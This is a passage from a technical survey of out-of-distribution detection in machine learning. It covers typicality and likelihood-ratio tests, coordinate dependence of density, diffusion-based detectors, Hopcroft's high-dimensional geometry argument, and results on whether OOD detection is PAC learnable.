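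Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, concluded that a detector should flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose value of −log p(x) is within a small margin of its average, which is the entropy. For the Gaussian, this set is a thin shell with a radius of about 55. Their test works on batches of M inputs:

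1. Average −log p(x) over the training data to estimate the entropy.
2. Compute the same average for the new batch and take the absolute difference between the two.
3. Draw many batches of M held-out familiar inputs, and set the threshold so that 99% of their differences fall below it.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged using Glow. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of familiar batches.

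| Training data | Unfamiliar batches | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | house numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The good results mostly depend on having ten or more images from the same source, whereas a classifier usually has to accept or reject one image at a time. The test also fails whenever unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. The choice of model mattered as much as the data. When models were trained on clothing and tested on letters, the test flagged 99% of batches of two images with a VAE but only 1% of batches of 25 with PixelCNN.

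*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical and dense regions. Its test transforms the training data into a sequence that resembles white noise, and flags any input that doesn't resemble white noise after the same transformation.

### Changing the coordinates

Typicality tests keep the density and change how the detector uses it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the density itself. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates in which somebody records the input. If an invertible function f converts one set of coordinates into another, then

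density of f(x) = density of x ÷ stretch of f at x.

If a measurement follows a standard Gaussian, its density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.05 at 2. A new scale that stretches the region around 0 tenfold and leaves the region around 2 unchanged makes these densities 0.04 and 0.05, so the second point becomes the denser one. The new scale contains the same information, because anyone can convert back.

The Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions is a less contrived example, because both coordinate systems involved are standard. In Cartesian coordinates, the density is highest at the centre. If we instead describe each point by its distance r from the centre and a set of angles, the density is proportional to r^3,071 × e^(−r²/2), apart from a factor that depends on the angles. This is zero at the centre and highest at a distance of about 55.

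Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, whether an object is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it, just as a photograph of a cat shows a cat in any file format. Density thresholds and typicality tests both violate this principle. Under mild conditions, an invertible function can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every input has a density of 1 and neither method can reject anything. Another construction can give each input almost any chosen density. In two or more dimensions, the problem remains even if the overall distribution is fixed, because an invertible function can swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing that distribution.

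They illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the shades of black occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white, so the two have the same density. With a perfect density model, both kinds of test would flag only the dark grey pixels, which people can hardly distinguish from black.

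Le Lan and Dinh argue that ordinary pixel values may not be good enough either. Nobody chose them to mislead a detector, but they result from choices unrelated to anomalies, such as how manufacturers tune camera sensors and how the makers of a data set shrink its images. A designer may still find coordinates in which low density matches what people consider anomalous, but only with some idea of the anomalies.

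### Errors in the estimated model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. They argue that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, even with infinitely many samples. The true density of such images is then zero, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong.

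A model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones and still be very good by other standards. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to each of a million familiar images and none to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images, each of them has a probability of 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. Every unfamiliar image is now more likely than every familiar one, but 99% of the images the model generates are still familiar, and its average loss on familiar data has risen only from 13.82 to 13.83. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect. Something similar could happen with house numbers, because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

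The usual training method, which maximises the likelihood of the training data, encourages such errors. It heavily penalises a model for giving a real example almost no probability, but hardly penalises it for leaving a little probability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues retrained a PixelCNN-type model to lower the density of particular unfamiliar images, and found that it could still give familiar images a high likelihood. This kind of model can therefore do better, though the retraining used examples of the images to reject.

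They also argue that typical sets are an arbitrary standard. In a long sequence of tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of heads, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75% heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the typical set. In their view, typicality tests succeed because they correct a known error. If a model gives some unfamiliar images far too much density, unusually high density is a warning sign.

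Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and general-purpose ways of transforming images, neither of which is specific to the training data. Smooth images of house numbers fit these local patterns very well. When they changed the flow's layers so that it had to learn more about the content of the images, detection improved but the likelihoods got worse. This supports the view that the model's design matters, and shows that a better score on the training objective need not mean better detection.

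Zhang and colleagues also answer the coordinate argument. An input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still detect it. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies have zero density. Zhang and colleagues accept that their assumption that anomalies have zero density cannot be tested. Even if it holds, the trained models in these experiments do not output zero for unfamiliar images, so users must compare positive densities, and the result of that comparison depends on the coordinates.

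*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) combines elements of both views. It attributes the high densities to the low intrinsic dimension of the regions around simple images, meaning that the model lets images vary there in only a few independent directions. Such a region can have a high density but contain very little probability. The paper's proposed method uses one threshold for likelihood and another for intrinsic dimension, and it clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

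### Likelihood ratios

Another remedy compares the density with a second one. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that backgrounds dominated the likelihood of an image. For a model trained on clothing, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels was 0.85. Digits have more black around them than clothes do, so the model gave them higher likelihoods.

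To cancel the background, they trained a second model with the same design on corrupted copies of the training data. They typically replaced 10% to 20% of the values at random, which destroys shapes but preserves general statistics. The detection score is

log p(x) under the main model − log p(x) under the background model.

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out, leaving only the difference in content. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

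| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| 10 classes of bacteria | 60 other classes | 62.6% | 75.5% |

In the bacterial test, which Ovadia and colleagues also used, the known classes were discovered before 2011 and the unfamiliar ones after 2016. The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended strongly on its GC-content, the percentage of its letters that are G or C, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio removed most of that dependence. It also beat an ensemble of 20 classifiers, at 69.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance, at 52.5%, but it still ranked about a quarter of pairs wrongly. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of corruption on other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the method relied on some examples of the kind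 of data it was meant to detect.

Likelihood ratios also avoid the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the designer must specify the second distribution. Others have used a general image compressor or a model of a broad collection of images. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other score detects more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms, but only if those inputs really come from the second distribution.

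Li and colleagues use a small example to show how much detection depends on the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives low densities on both sides of 0, so it flags inputs around −2 as unfamiliar, although they are almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 86%. A model whose mean is wrongly set far below 0 gives higher densities to smaller inputs. This ranks inputs in the same order as the true ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density, so the model reaches the maximum AUROC of about 92%. This worse density model detects better only because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right of the familiar ones, and it would do much worse than chance if they lay to the left.

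### Diffusion-based detectors

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted images, have since become a standard way to generate images. They can also serve as detectors, for example by measuring how well they remove noise from a given image. Early results were uneven. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists scores for LMD, a diffusion-based detector from 2023. When trained on CIFAR-10, LMD detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.2%, so the 2018 failure had disappeared for that pair. But it reached only 55.7% on celebrity faces and 60.4% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, could fail badly as a detection score.

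*DUO* (2026) reports that its score reaches an average AUROC of 89.7% over 12 pairs of image collections, up from 83.8% for EigenScore, the strongest earlier label-free method in its comparison. Designers still have to choose how much noise to add before measuring the loss, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this choice can change how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

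The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of generative model. On the nine pairs where LMD averaged 86.8%, a plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 99.0% using features from DINOv3, a large image model pre-trained without labels. This method needed one network pass per image, compared with about 10,000 for LMD. The comparison is uneven because DINOv3's pre-training images may resemble the out-of-distribution test images.

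Zhou, Zhou and Li (2024), in *NODI*, combined the two approaches by training a diffusion model on features from an image classifier or similar network. The model predicts the noise that separates an input's features from those of the training data, and more noise means a less familiar input. On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC for the harder collections of unfamiliar images by 2.3 to 3.7 points over earlier methods. *NODI* also derives an exact formula for the noise an ideal diffusion model would predict. It is a weighted average of the differences between the input's features and those of the training examples, with the nearest examples counting most. When the features came from any of three vision transformers, the formula detected unfamiliar images almost as well as the trained model, so in those cases the diffusion model added little to a distance between features.

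### Different from what?

The instruction to flag inputs "from a different distribution" does not by itself define a task. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, any score computed from a single input is no better than guessing against some alternative distributions, even if the designer knows the training distribution exactly. Their example starts with a two-dimensional Gaussian and flips the sign of each sample's second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new distribution occupies only half the plane, but every point is as far from the centre as before, so the densities are distributed exactly as they were. Density thresholds and typicality tests therefore both have an AUROC of 50%. A score based on whether the signs agree would reach 75%, but it would miss any change that doesn't affect the signs.

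A designer therefore has to specify an alternative distribution or choose which features of the input matter. These choices are closely related mathematically. Using a density threshold means assuming, as in the extension of Chow's rule, that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the coordinates or features in which the designer measures density.

The right reference depends on what the detector is for. Ren and colleagues treated GC-content as a nuisance because they wanted to recognise new classes of bacteria by their characteristic patterns. A laboratory checking whether its sequencing machine had started to favour some letters over others would need a detector that responds to GC-content and ignores new species. Both groups could train on the same sequences and estimate the same density, but they would need to flag different inputs.

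## Hopcroft's case for a fundamental problem, 2019 to 2023

The dispute over density models was partly about what counts as unfamiliar. John Hopcroft, a computer scientist at Cornell University, found that nobody could define mathematically what counts as a familiar image, such as an image of a cat. Hopcroft won the 1986 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on algorithms and data structures. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The deep learning revolution with John Hopcroft* (2017) describes his later interest in why deep learning works so well.

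Sharon Yixuan Li, Hopcroft's former doctoral student and a co-author of ODIN, told UW-Madison (2020) that she first encountered machine learning in his course on the mathematics of data science.

In *Research in deep learning*, a 2019 lecture in Heidelberg, Hopcroft suggested that "fooling may be a fundamental issue in high dimensional space". By fooling he meant that a minor change to any image can make a network assign it any other label, such as "automobile" for a cat. This differs from the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, most of which resembled no object. Hopcroft's slides never mention OOD detection, so any conclusion about detection is an inference from the lecture.

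The lecture's main theme was that practice was ahead of theory. Hopcroft compared deep learning to aeroplanes, which flew before anyone had worked out aerodynamics. One of his examples was stochastic gradient descent, a training method that adjusts the network after each image instead of after all 100,000. It is much faster, and nobody had explained why it also usually finds a better solution. In his abstract for the lecture, Hopcroft proposes a way towards a theory that universities could teach.

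### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

Hopcroft asked whether one can divide a space into 100 categories so intermingled that almost every point is a tiny step from each of the other 99. He thought this unlikely in two dimensions but possible on a sphere in many dimensions. His slides support the claim with pictures, but the distances are easy to calculate.

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers. If we subtract the mid-grey value from each number and scale the resulting vector to length 1, the image becomes a point on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions.

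1. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/3,072, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Over the whole sphere, each coordinate follows almost exactly a Gaussian distribution with that standard deviation.
2. Choose any direction as north. Only 1% of the surface is more than 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.042, above the equator, and only 1% is more than 0.042 below it. The other 98% is a thin band around the equator, even though the poles are at heights of 1 and −1.
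3. Suppose a category consists of the northernmost 1% of the surface. Any point above −0.042 can reach it by moving at most about 0.084, and 99% of the surface is above −0.042.
4. A cap of this kind is the worst case. By the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, no other region of the same area has fewer points within a given distance of it. At least 99% of points are therefore within about 0.084 of any region that holds 1% of the surface, whatever its shape.

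Two random points on this sphere are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about √2, or 1.41, apart. So a typical member of a category is usually at least 17 times as far away as the nearest one.

At a slightly larger distance, 0.11, most points are close to all the other categories at once. At least 99.99% of points are within that distance of any one category that holds 1% of the surface. The exceptions for the 99 other categories add up to at most about 1% of points, so at least 99% are within 0.11 of every category.

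On a sphere in three dimensions, step 3 would require a distance of 1.96, almost the full diameter. Categories can be close together in low dimensions too, as in a mosaic of tiny tiles in 100 colours. But in high dimensions, even the most compact arrangement leaves them close together.

A distance of 0.084 means a change 8.4% as large as the image. If the pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 60 on a scale of 0 to 255, the change is typically about 5 per value, which is hard to see.

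### From the sphere to photographs

The calculation gives every point on the sphere equal weight, and a random point looks like television static. Photographs take up a tiny part of the surface, so they could all be among the 1% of points that the result leaves out.

Hopcroft's own picture of a category raises the same difficulty. He wanted to construct artificial 200-dimensional categories inside a 1,024-dimensional space. Such a category takes up zero percent of the surface, just as a line has no area, so the inequality gives no useful limit on how far other points are from it.

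The argument works better for the regions that a classifier assigns to each label, because a classifier labels static too. Even a region that covers only a millionth of the surface is within 0.13 of 99% of all points. But photographs could be among the exceptions. The evidence that small changes fool networks on photographs comes from experiments, and the geometry only makes their results less surprising.

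Closeness also doesn't explain why a fooled network is wrong. If cats and automobiles together filled the sphere, a small change could turn a cat into an actual automobile, and the new label would be correct. The label is wrong because people still see a cat, which means the network's boundary is in a different place from theirs. The calculation applies equally to a perfect classifier and a bad one, so it cannot explain why the two boundaries differ.

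The more serious limitation for detection is that an image from a new class, such as an aeroplane, is not a slightly altered image from a known class, such as a cat. A small step generally has to be in a carefully chosen direction to cross a nearby boundary. In the example, a point on the equator must climb 0.042 to reach the northern category, but a random step of length 0.084 typically changes its height by only 0.0015, about 1/28 of the required climb. An attacker who can compute the right direction will cross the boundary, but random noise of the same size almost never will, and new classes usually appear without an attacker.

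The geometry does apply to attacks on detectors. A detector divides inputs into those it accepts and those it rejects. If each group holds at least 1% of the sphere, at least 98% of points are within 0.084 of both groups, so a small, well-chosen change could get most unfamiliar points accepted. This gives reason to expect detectors to be as easy to fool as classifiers, but not to expect them to miss an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane.

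### The undefined set of cat images

Another part of the lecture is more directly relevant to detection. Many researchers say that cat images form a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface inside the space of all images. Its dimension is the number of independent ways a cat image can change slightly and still be a cat image. Hopcroft and his colleagues tried to measure this dimension.

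They worked with activation vectors, the lists of numbers a network computes internally for each image. The vectors for a thousand cat images were far apart, so they added random noise to one cat image to get a thousand vectors close together. They then measured the dimension of the flat surface tangent to these vectors. They realised that the question was harder than it looked, because they had no mathematical definition of the set of cat images.

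The dimension of the set of cat images depends on what we decide to call a cat image, so collecting more photographs would not settle it. Random noise can move an image in all 3,072 directions, so if a cat photograph with a little static still counts as a cat image, the set has 3,072 dimensions. The dimension may be much lower if we count only images that a camera could have produced, because that excludes most of the noisy copies.

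Hopcroft proposed constructing categories that do have definitions, training networks on them and checking whether the networks behave as they do on CIFAR-10. If so, researchers could prove theorems about the artificial categories. His first example was a two-dimensional category of images of the letter T, in a space of 100 dimensions. One of his students had already used ten-by-ten images of letters to study what individual units in a small network learn.

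A category of this kind would make detection simple. Suppose, for illustration, that a T consists of a horizontal bar across the top row and a vertical stem of nine pixels below it, and that every image in the category has the form

image = a × bar + b × stem,

where a and b set the brightness of the two parts. To test a new image, find the a and b that fit it best and subtract the result. If nothing is left over, the image is in the category. For a plain vertical stroke ten pixels tall, the best fit is a = 0.1 and b = 1, which leaves a remainder of length 0.95, so the detector rejects it. The detector needs no examples of other letters, because the definition already excludes them. The definition is too generous, though. It includes a blank image (a = b = 0), as any vector space must, which may be one reason Hopcroft said he would prefer manifolds.

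Nobody can write such a formula for cats. Held-out photographs that people have labelled can replace it when testing a classifier. They only partly replace it when testing a detector because, as with the early density thresholds, they show how many familiar inputs the detector rejects but not how many unfamiliar ones it catches. The missing definition therefore matters more for detection than for classification.

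It also affects how researchers score detectors. Suppose a test contains 100 images from outside the training classes, 20 of them of lynxes. A detector that accepts the lynxes as cats and rejects the rest has accepted 20% of the unfamiliar images. If the test's designers decide that a lynx is a kind of cat and remove the lynxes, the same detector accepts none.

Most designers want an OOD detector to respond to new kinds of object but ignore changes such as a new camera or a different way of cropping. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes leave a cat a cat, which amounts to supplying the missing definition of a cat. The formal task, telling whether an input came from the training distribution, needs no such definition, but it treats every difference as relevant, including the camera and the cropping. Of the ideas in Hopcroft's lecture, the missing definition gives the better reason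 to call detection fundamental, although he presented it as an obstacle to a theory of deep learning in general.

### Other reasons for calling the problem basic

Sharon Li's reasons are practical. In 2020 she called the ability to recognise OOD inputs "an essential building block" for using machine learning safely in the open world. In *Sharon Li*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, she argues that real use rarely meets the "closed-world assumption" that test data come from the training distribution. Her 2021 essay gives the example of an object detector trained on driving scenes that made overconfident predictions about a helicopter and a cow. The "fundamental problem" she describes there goes beyond detection to include learning from the unfamiliar inputs over time.

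This argument depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how much harm follows, not on a theory of high-dimensional space. Not every accident involves an unfamiliar kind of object, however. L&S Magazine, published by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that Li cited a fatal crash in which a car's autopilot failed to recognise a tractor-trailer crossing the road. Tractor-trailers are unlikely to be a new class for a driving system. An unusual view of a familiar object is closer to covariate shift, so a detector for new classes might not have helped.

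According to the same article, some researchers openly wondered whether the problem was worth solving when Li and her collaborators presented their first detection algorithms. Many were then trying to raise accuracy on ImageNet by a few tenths of a percentage point. Detection could only look harmful on that test, because every test image belongs to a listed class. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would reject one image in twenty, and there would be no unfamiliar images for it to detect. The doubts may therefore have had as much to do with what the standard test measured as with whether unfamiliar inputs mattered.

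Opinion had changed by 2023, when MIT Technology Review's *As AI models are released into the wild* (2023) profiled Li as the magazine's first Innovator of the Year. By then her work also included a prize-winning theoretical analysis of when detection is possible. The magazine reported that Google had set up a team to build OOD detection into its products. *L&S Magazine* described Li's progress as a fall in errors from 50% to under 5% on a simple image task. The gains were much smaller on harder tests, as the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues showed for ImageNet images that resemble the training classes.

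*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides research on machine learning safety into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks had earlier proposed softmax confidence as a detector. The paper places anomaly detection under monitoring, next to the detection of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model. AIhub's summary, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), explains that anomaly detectors could warn human operators of hazards, reveal malicious uses or pick out novel cases for review, but that those based on deep learning were "not highly reliable". Calibration is a separate problem on the same list. Resistance to the small changes in Hopcroft's lecture would fall under robustness, so this scheme also treats inputs that fool a model and unfamiliar inputs as different problems.

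The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich approaches the subject through safety engineering. In *ML for Safety Engineering*, Dietterich (2025) points out that organisations tend to drift towards the limits of safe operation, and that their surroundings change in ways nobody planned for. Somebody has to notice and compensate, and he observes that only humans did this at the time. He proposes counting detected anomalies and near misses, because they give evidence of new ways to fail before anyone is harmed.

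This use is less demanding than deciding whether to answer each input. A detector with an FPR95 of 60% flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. In 10,000 familiar inputs, it raises about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. If 300 of the 10,000 are unfamiliar, it raises about 605. Most of those alarms are false and the detector misses about 180 of the 300 unfamiliar inputs, but the total is almost five standard deviations above normal, so a safety team would know that something had changed. This assumes that the false alarm rate on familiar inputs stays at 5%, but a change in lighting could raise it even if no new kind of object appeared.

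The word "fundamental" can also describe a fault in the methods. In a 2025 critique, Yucen Lily Li (not Sharon Li) and colleagues find a "fundamental misalignment" between what common detectors compute and the question of whether an input is OOD. Their criticism doesn't establish how hard detection would be with a better objective.

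## Whether detection can be learned, 2020 to 2026

Learning theory has an exact definition of a learnable problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Sharon Li and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OOD detection and found that if the training algorithm receives only familiar data, detection is learnable only under restrictive conditions. Other researchers also gave the algorithm a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, and obtained guarantees that hold however the inputs change, provided the labelling rule stays the same.

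### PAC learning

A PAC problem starts with a fixed class of candidate classifiers, such as all thresholds on one measurement. The learner receives n labelled examples from an unknown distribution and picks a candidate. The class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at which the learner's error is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. With two labels, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For example, if each candidate labels measurements above its threshold "dog" and the rest "cat", a single measurement can get either label, but no candidate labels the smaller of two measurements "dog" and the larger "cat". The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1. If some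 candidate makes no errors, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε.

### Adding a distribution that supplies no examples

Fang and colleagues keep this set-up but add an OOD distribution, whose inputs appear only after training. The classifier may answer with one of the listed classes or with "OOD". Its risk is

R(α) = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out.

R_in is the expected loss on ID inputs, from both wrong classes and false alarms. R_out is the expected loss on OOD inputs, and α is the share of inputs that are OOD. If every error has a loss of 1, a classifier that errs on 5% of ID inputs and accepts 60% of OOD inputs has a risk of 10.5% at α = 0.1.

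Detection is learnable for a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions if one algorithm, trained on ID data alone, approaches the lowest risk that any candidate detector achieves. It must do so at a single rate for every pair and every share α of OOD inputs, because the designer knows neither the OOD distribution nor α.

They prove that this requires

lowest R(α) = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out for every α.

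Each "lowest" is a minimum over the candidates. The condition means that a single candidate must be nearly the best on ID inputs and nearly the best on OOD inputs at once. The proof is short:

1. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so the learner's choice cannot depend on α.
2. Let a and b be the learner's expected risks on ID and OOD inputs after n examples. Its total risk is (1 − α)a + αb, which is a straight line when plotted against α.
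3. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lowest possible risk at every α as n grows, and a limit of straight lines is straight.
4. The lowest possible risk must therefore be a straight line too, running from the lowest R_in at α = 0 to the lowest R_out at α = 1.

### When the distributions overlap

In the earlier example, ID and OOD inputs follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the best detector accepts everything below 1, the point where the two densities are equal. It rejects the 15.9% of ID inputs above 1 and accepts the 15.9% of OOD inputs below it. No detector can have an error rate below 15.9%, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

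The straight-line condition fails here. A detector that accepts everything has an R_in of zero, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of zero, so the line would have to be zero throughout, but the lowest risk is 15.9% when half the inputs are OOD. If only a tenth of inputs are OOD, the best threshold moves to 2.10 and the risk drops to 7.0%, while a detector that keeps its threshold at 1 still errs 15.9% of the time. A learner cannot determine the best threshold from the familiar data.

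Overlap therefore sets a minimum error that no method can avoid, and it makes the best threshold depend on the unknown share α. Only the second effect makes the problem unlearnable, since learnability requires matching the best candidate, however high its error. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the designer knows α in advance.

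AUROC does not depend on α, but using it does not guarantee that detection can be learned. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar condition for AUROC, this time across different OOD distributions, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of the work. Ranking lower inputs as more likely to be ID gives an AUROC of 92% when the OOD mean is 2, but only 8% when it is −2. Ranking inputs by closeness to 0 gives 86% in either case, and no ranking does better on an even mixture of the two. The condition requires the best AUROC on the mixture to equal the average of the best AUROCs for the two cases, which is 92%. Because 86% falls short of this, no learner can approach the best ranking in both cases from ID data alone.

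### When the distributions do not overlap

Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over all pairs, because some pairs overlap. The only exception is when the candidates all accept and reject exactly the same inputs. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a class with finite VC dimension is learnable under every distribution.

They then assume that the two supports, the regions where ID and OOD inputs can occur, do not overlap, so a perfect detector exists for every pair. Detection is still not learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension, for each input at least one candidate rejects it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a candidate can accept.

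Suppose the line from 0 to 1 is divided into a billion cells separated by tiny gaps. A random half of the cells are familiar and the rest unfamiliar, and the learner receives 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the familiar half. The chance that at least two of these points share a cell is about one in a thousand, so the sample looks just like 1,000 points drawn from the whole line. Each cell without a training point is still almost exactly as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, and only two in a million new familiar inputs land in a cell that contains a training point. On an equal mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, any detector will therefore be wrong about half the time, on average over the possible arrangements of cells.

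A larger sample helps when there are a billion cells, but the cells could be even smaller. If the in-distribution and out-of-distribution supports can be any sets that do not overlap, a learner cannot determine from a finite sample whether the gaps between the sampled points are in-distribution.

For ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when the in-distribution and OOD supports don't overlap, given a large enough network, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that apply softmax confidence, ODIN's temperature or the energy score to such a network. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel value is one of 256 numbers, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. A detector that accepts only the images in its training sample never accepts an OOD image, but if in-distribution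 images are varied, recognising most of them could require a sample nearly as large as the number of possible images.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, one of which applies when the ID distribution comes from a finite list. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution on the list, a single candidate is nearly the best both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that could accompany them. They justify the finite list by noting that researchers have only finitely many data sets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This argument is weak for deployment, because the distribution of a new hospital's scans may not be on any list a designer could write in advance.

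Another result assumes that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs covers a region of finite size, with a density that is never very high or very low. If the class of candidates also has limited capacity and includes one that makes no errors, detection is learnable, and the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. The density bound prevents OOD inputs from concentrating in a tiny gap, and the limited capacity rules out arbitrarily fine cells. The density assumption is a looser version of the one behind earlier density thresholds, which was that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly.

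Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by changing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri use non-uniform learnability, in which the learner must still reach any chosen accuracy and eventually stop, but the number of examples it draws may depend on the distribution. The table shows their main results.

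| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports do not overlap | no | no |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the ID or the OOD density varies smoothly | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
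| As above, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

The result for distance τ has the simplest algorithm, which accepts every input within τ of a training example. By assumption, it never accepts an OOD input. It may reject many ID inputs at first, but the learner can check fresh ID examples and stop once nearly all of them fall within τ of an earlier one. The learner can't know beforehand how many examples this will take. If the ID inputs form ten equally common, widely separated clusters, 100 examples will almost certainly reach them all. If they form a million such clusters, 100 examples reach at most one in ten thousand. A known maximum width limits the number of clusters and so restores uniform learnability.

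Smoothness works for a similar reason. An ID density that changes gradually must be close to zero near any OOD region, so few ID inputs lie near the boundary.

In a convex region, every point between two familiar points is also familiar, so the learner can accept everything its training examples enclose. But suppose 99% of familiar inputs lie on a circle and 1% lie inside it. Any finite set of points on the circle encloses a polygon, and a new point on the circle almost always falls outside that polygon. The learner therefore rejects at least 99% of familiar inputs, however many examples it draws. The last row of the table excludes this case because a distribution with a density cannot put 99% of its inputs on a curve.

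Non-uniform learning does not help with the cells, because the learner must decide when to stop. If the whole line from 0 to 1 is familiar, the learner must eventually stop and accept most of it. But if only some cells are familiar and the cells are fine enough, the sample would look the same, and the learner would accept most of the unfamiliar cells too. Garov and Chaudhuri use this argument and an example of VC dimension 1 to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough whenever a perfect detector exists.

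Besides needing an unpredictable number of samples, the positive results require the designer to know τ or the degree of smoothness in advance. The distance τ depends partly on unfamiliar inputs, so the designer cannot determine it from familiar data alone. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work on benchmarks because the data have properties like these. That is plausible for images that look very different from the training data, but less so for the close cases where detectors do badly. Fang and colleagues note that some close cases may involve overlap, and they leave the theory of such cases as an open question.

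### Abstaining under arbitrary shift

If a designer can collect unlabelled inputs from deployment, much less knowledge about unfamiliar inputs is necessary. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define a problem called PQ learning. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a test distribution Q, which may be anything. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. With high probability, this must satisfy

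share of Q answered wrongly + share of P rejected ≤ ε.

The definition does not limit how much of Q the learner rejects, because rejecting everything may be right if Q has nothing in common with P. They prove that the share of Q rejected is at most the share of P rejected plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of inputs. If that distance is 0.1 and the learner rejects 2% of P, it rejects at most 12% of Q.

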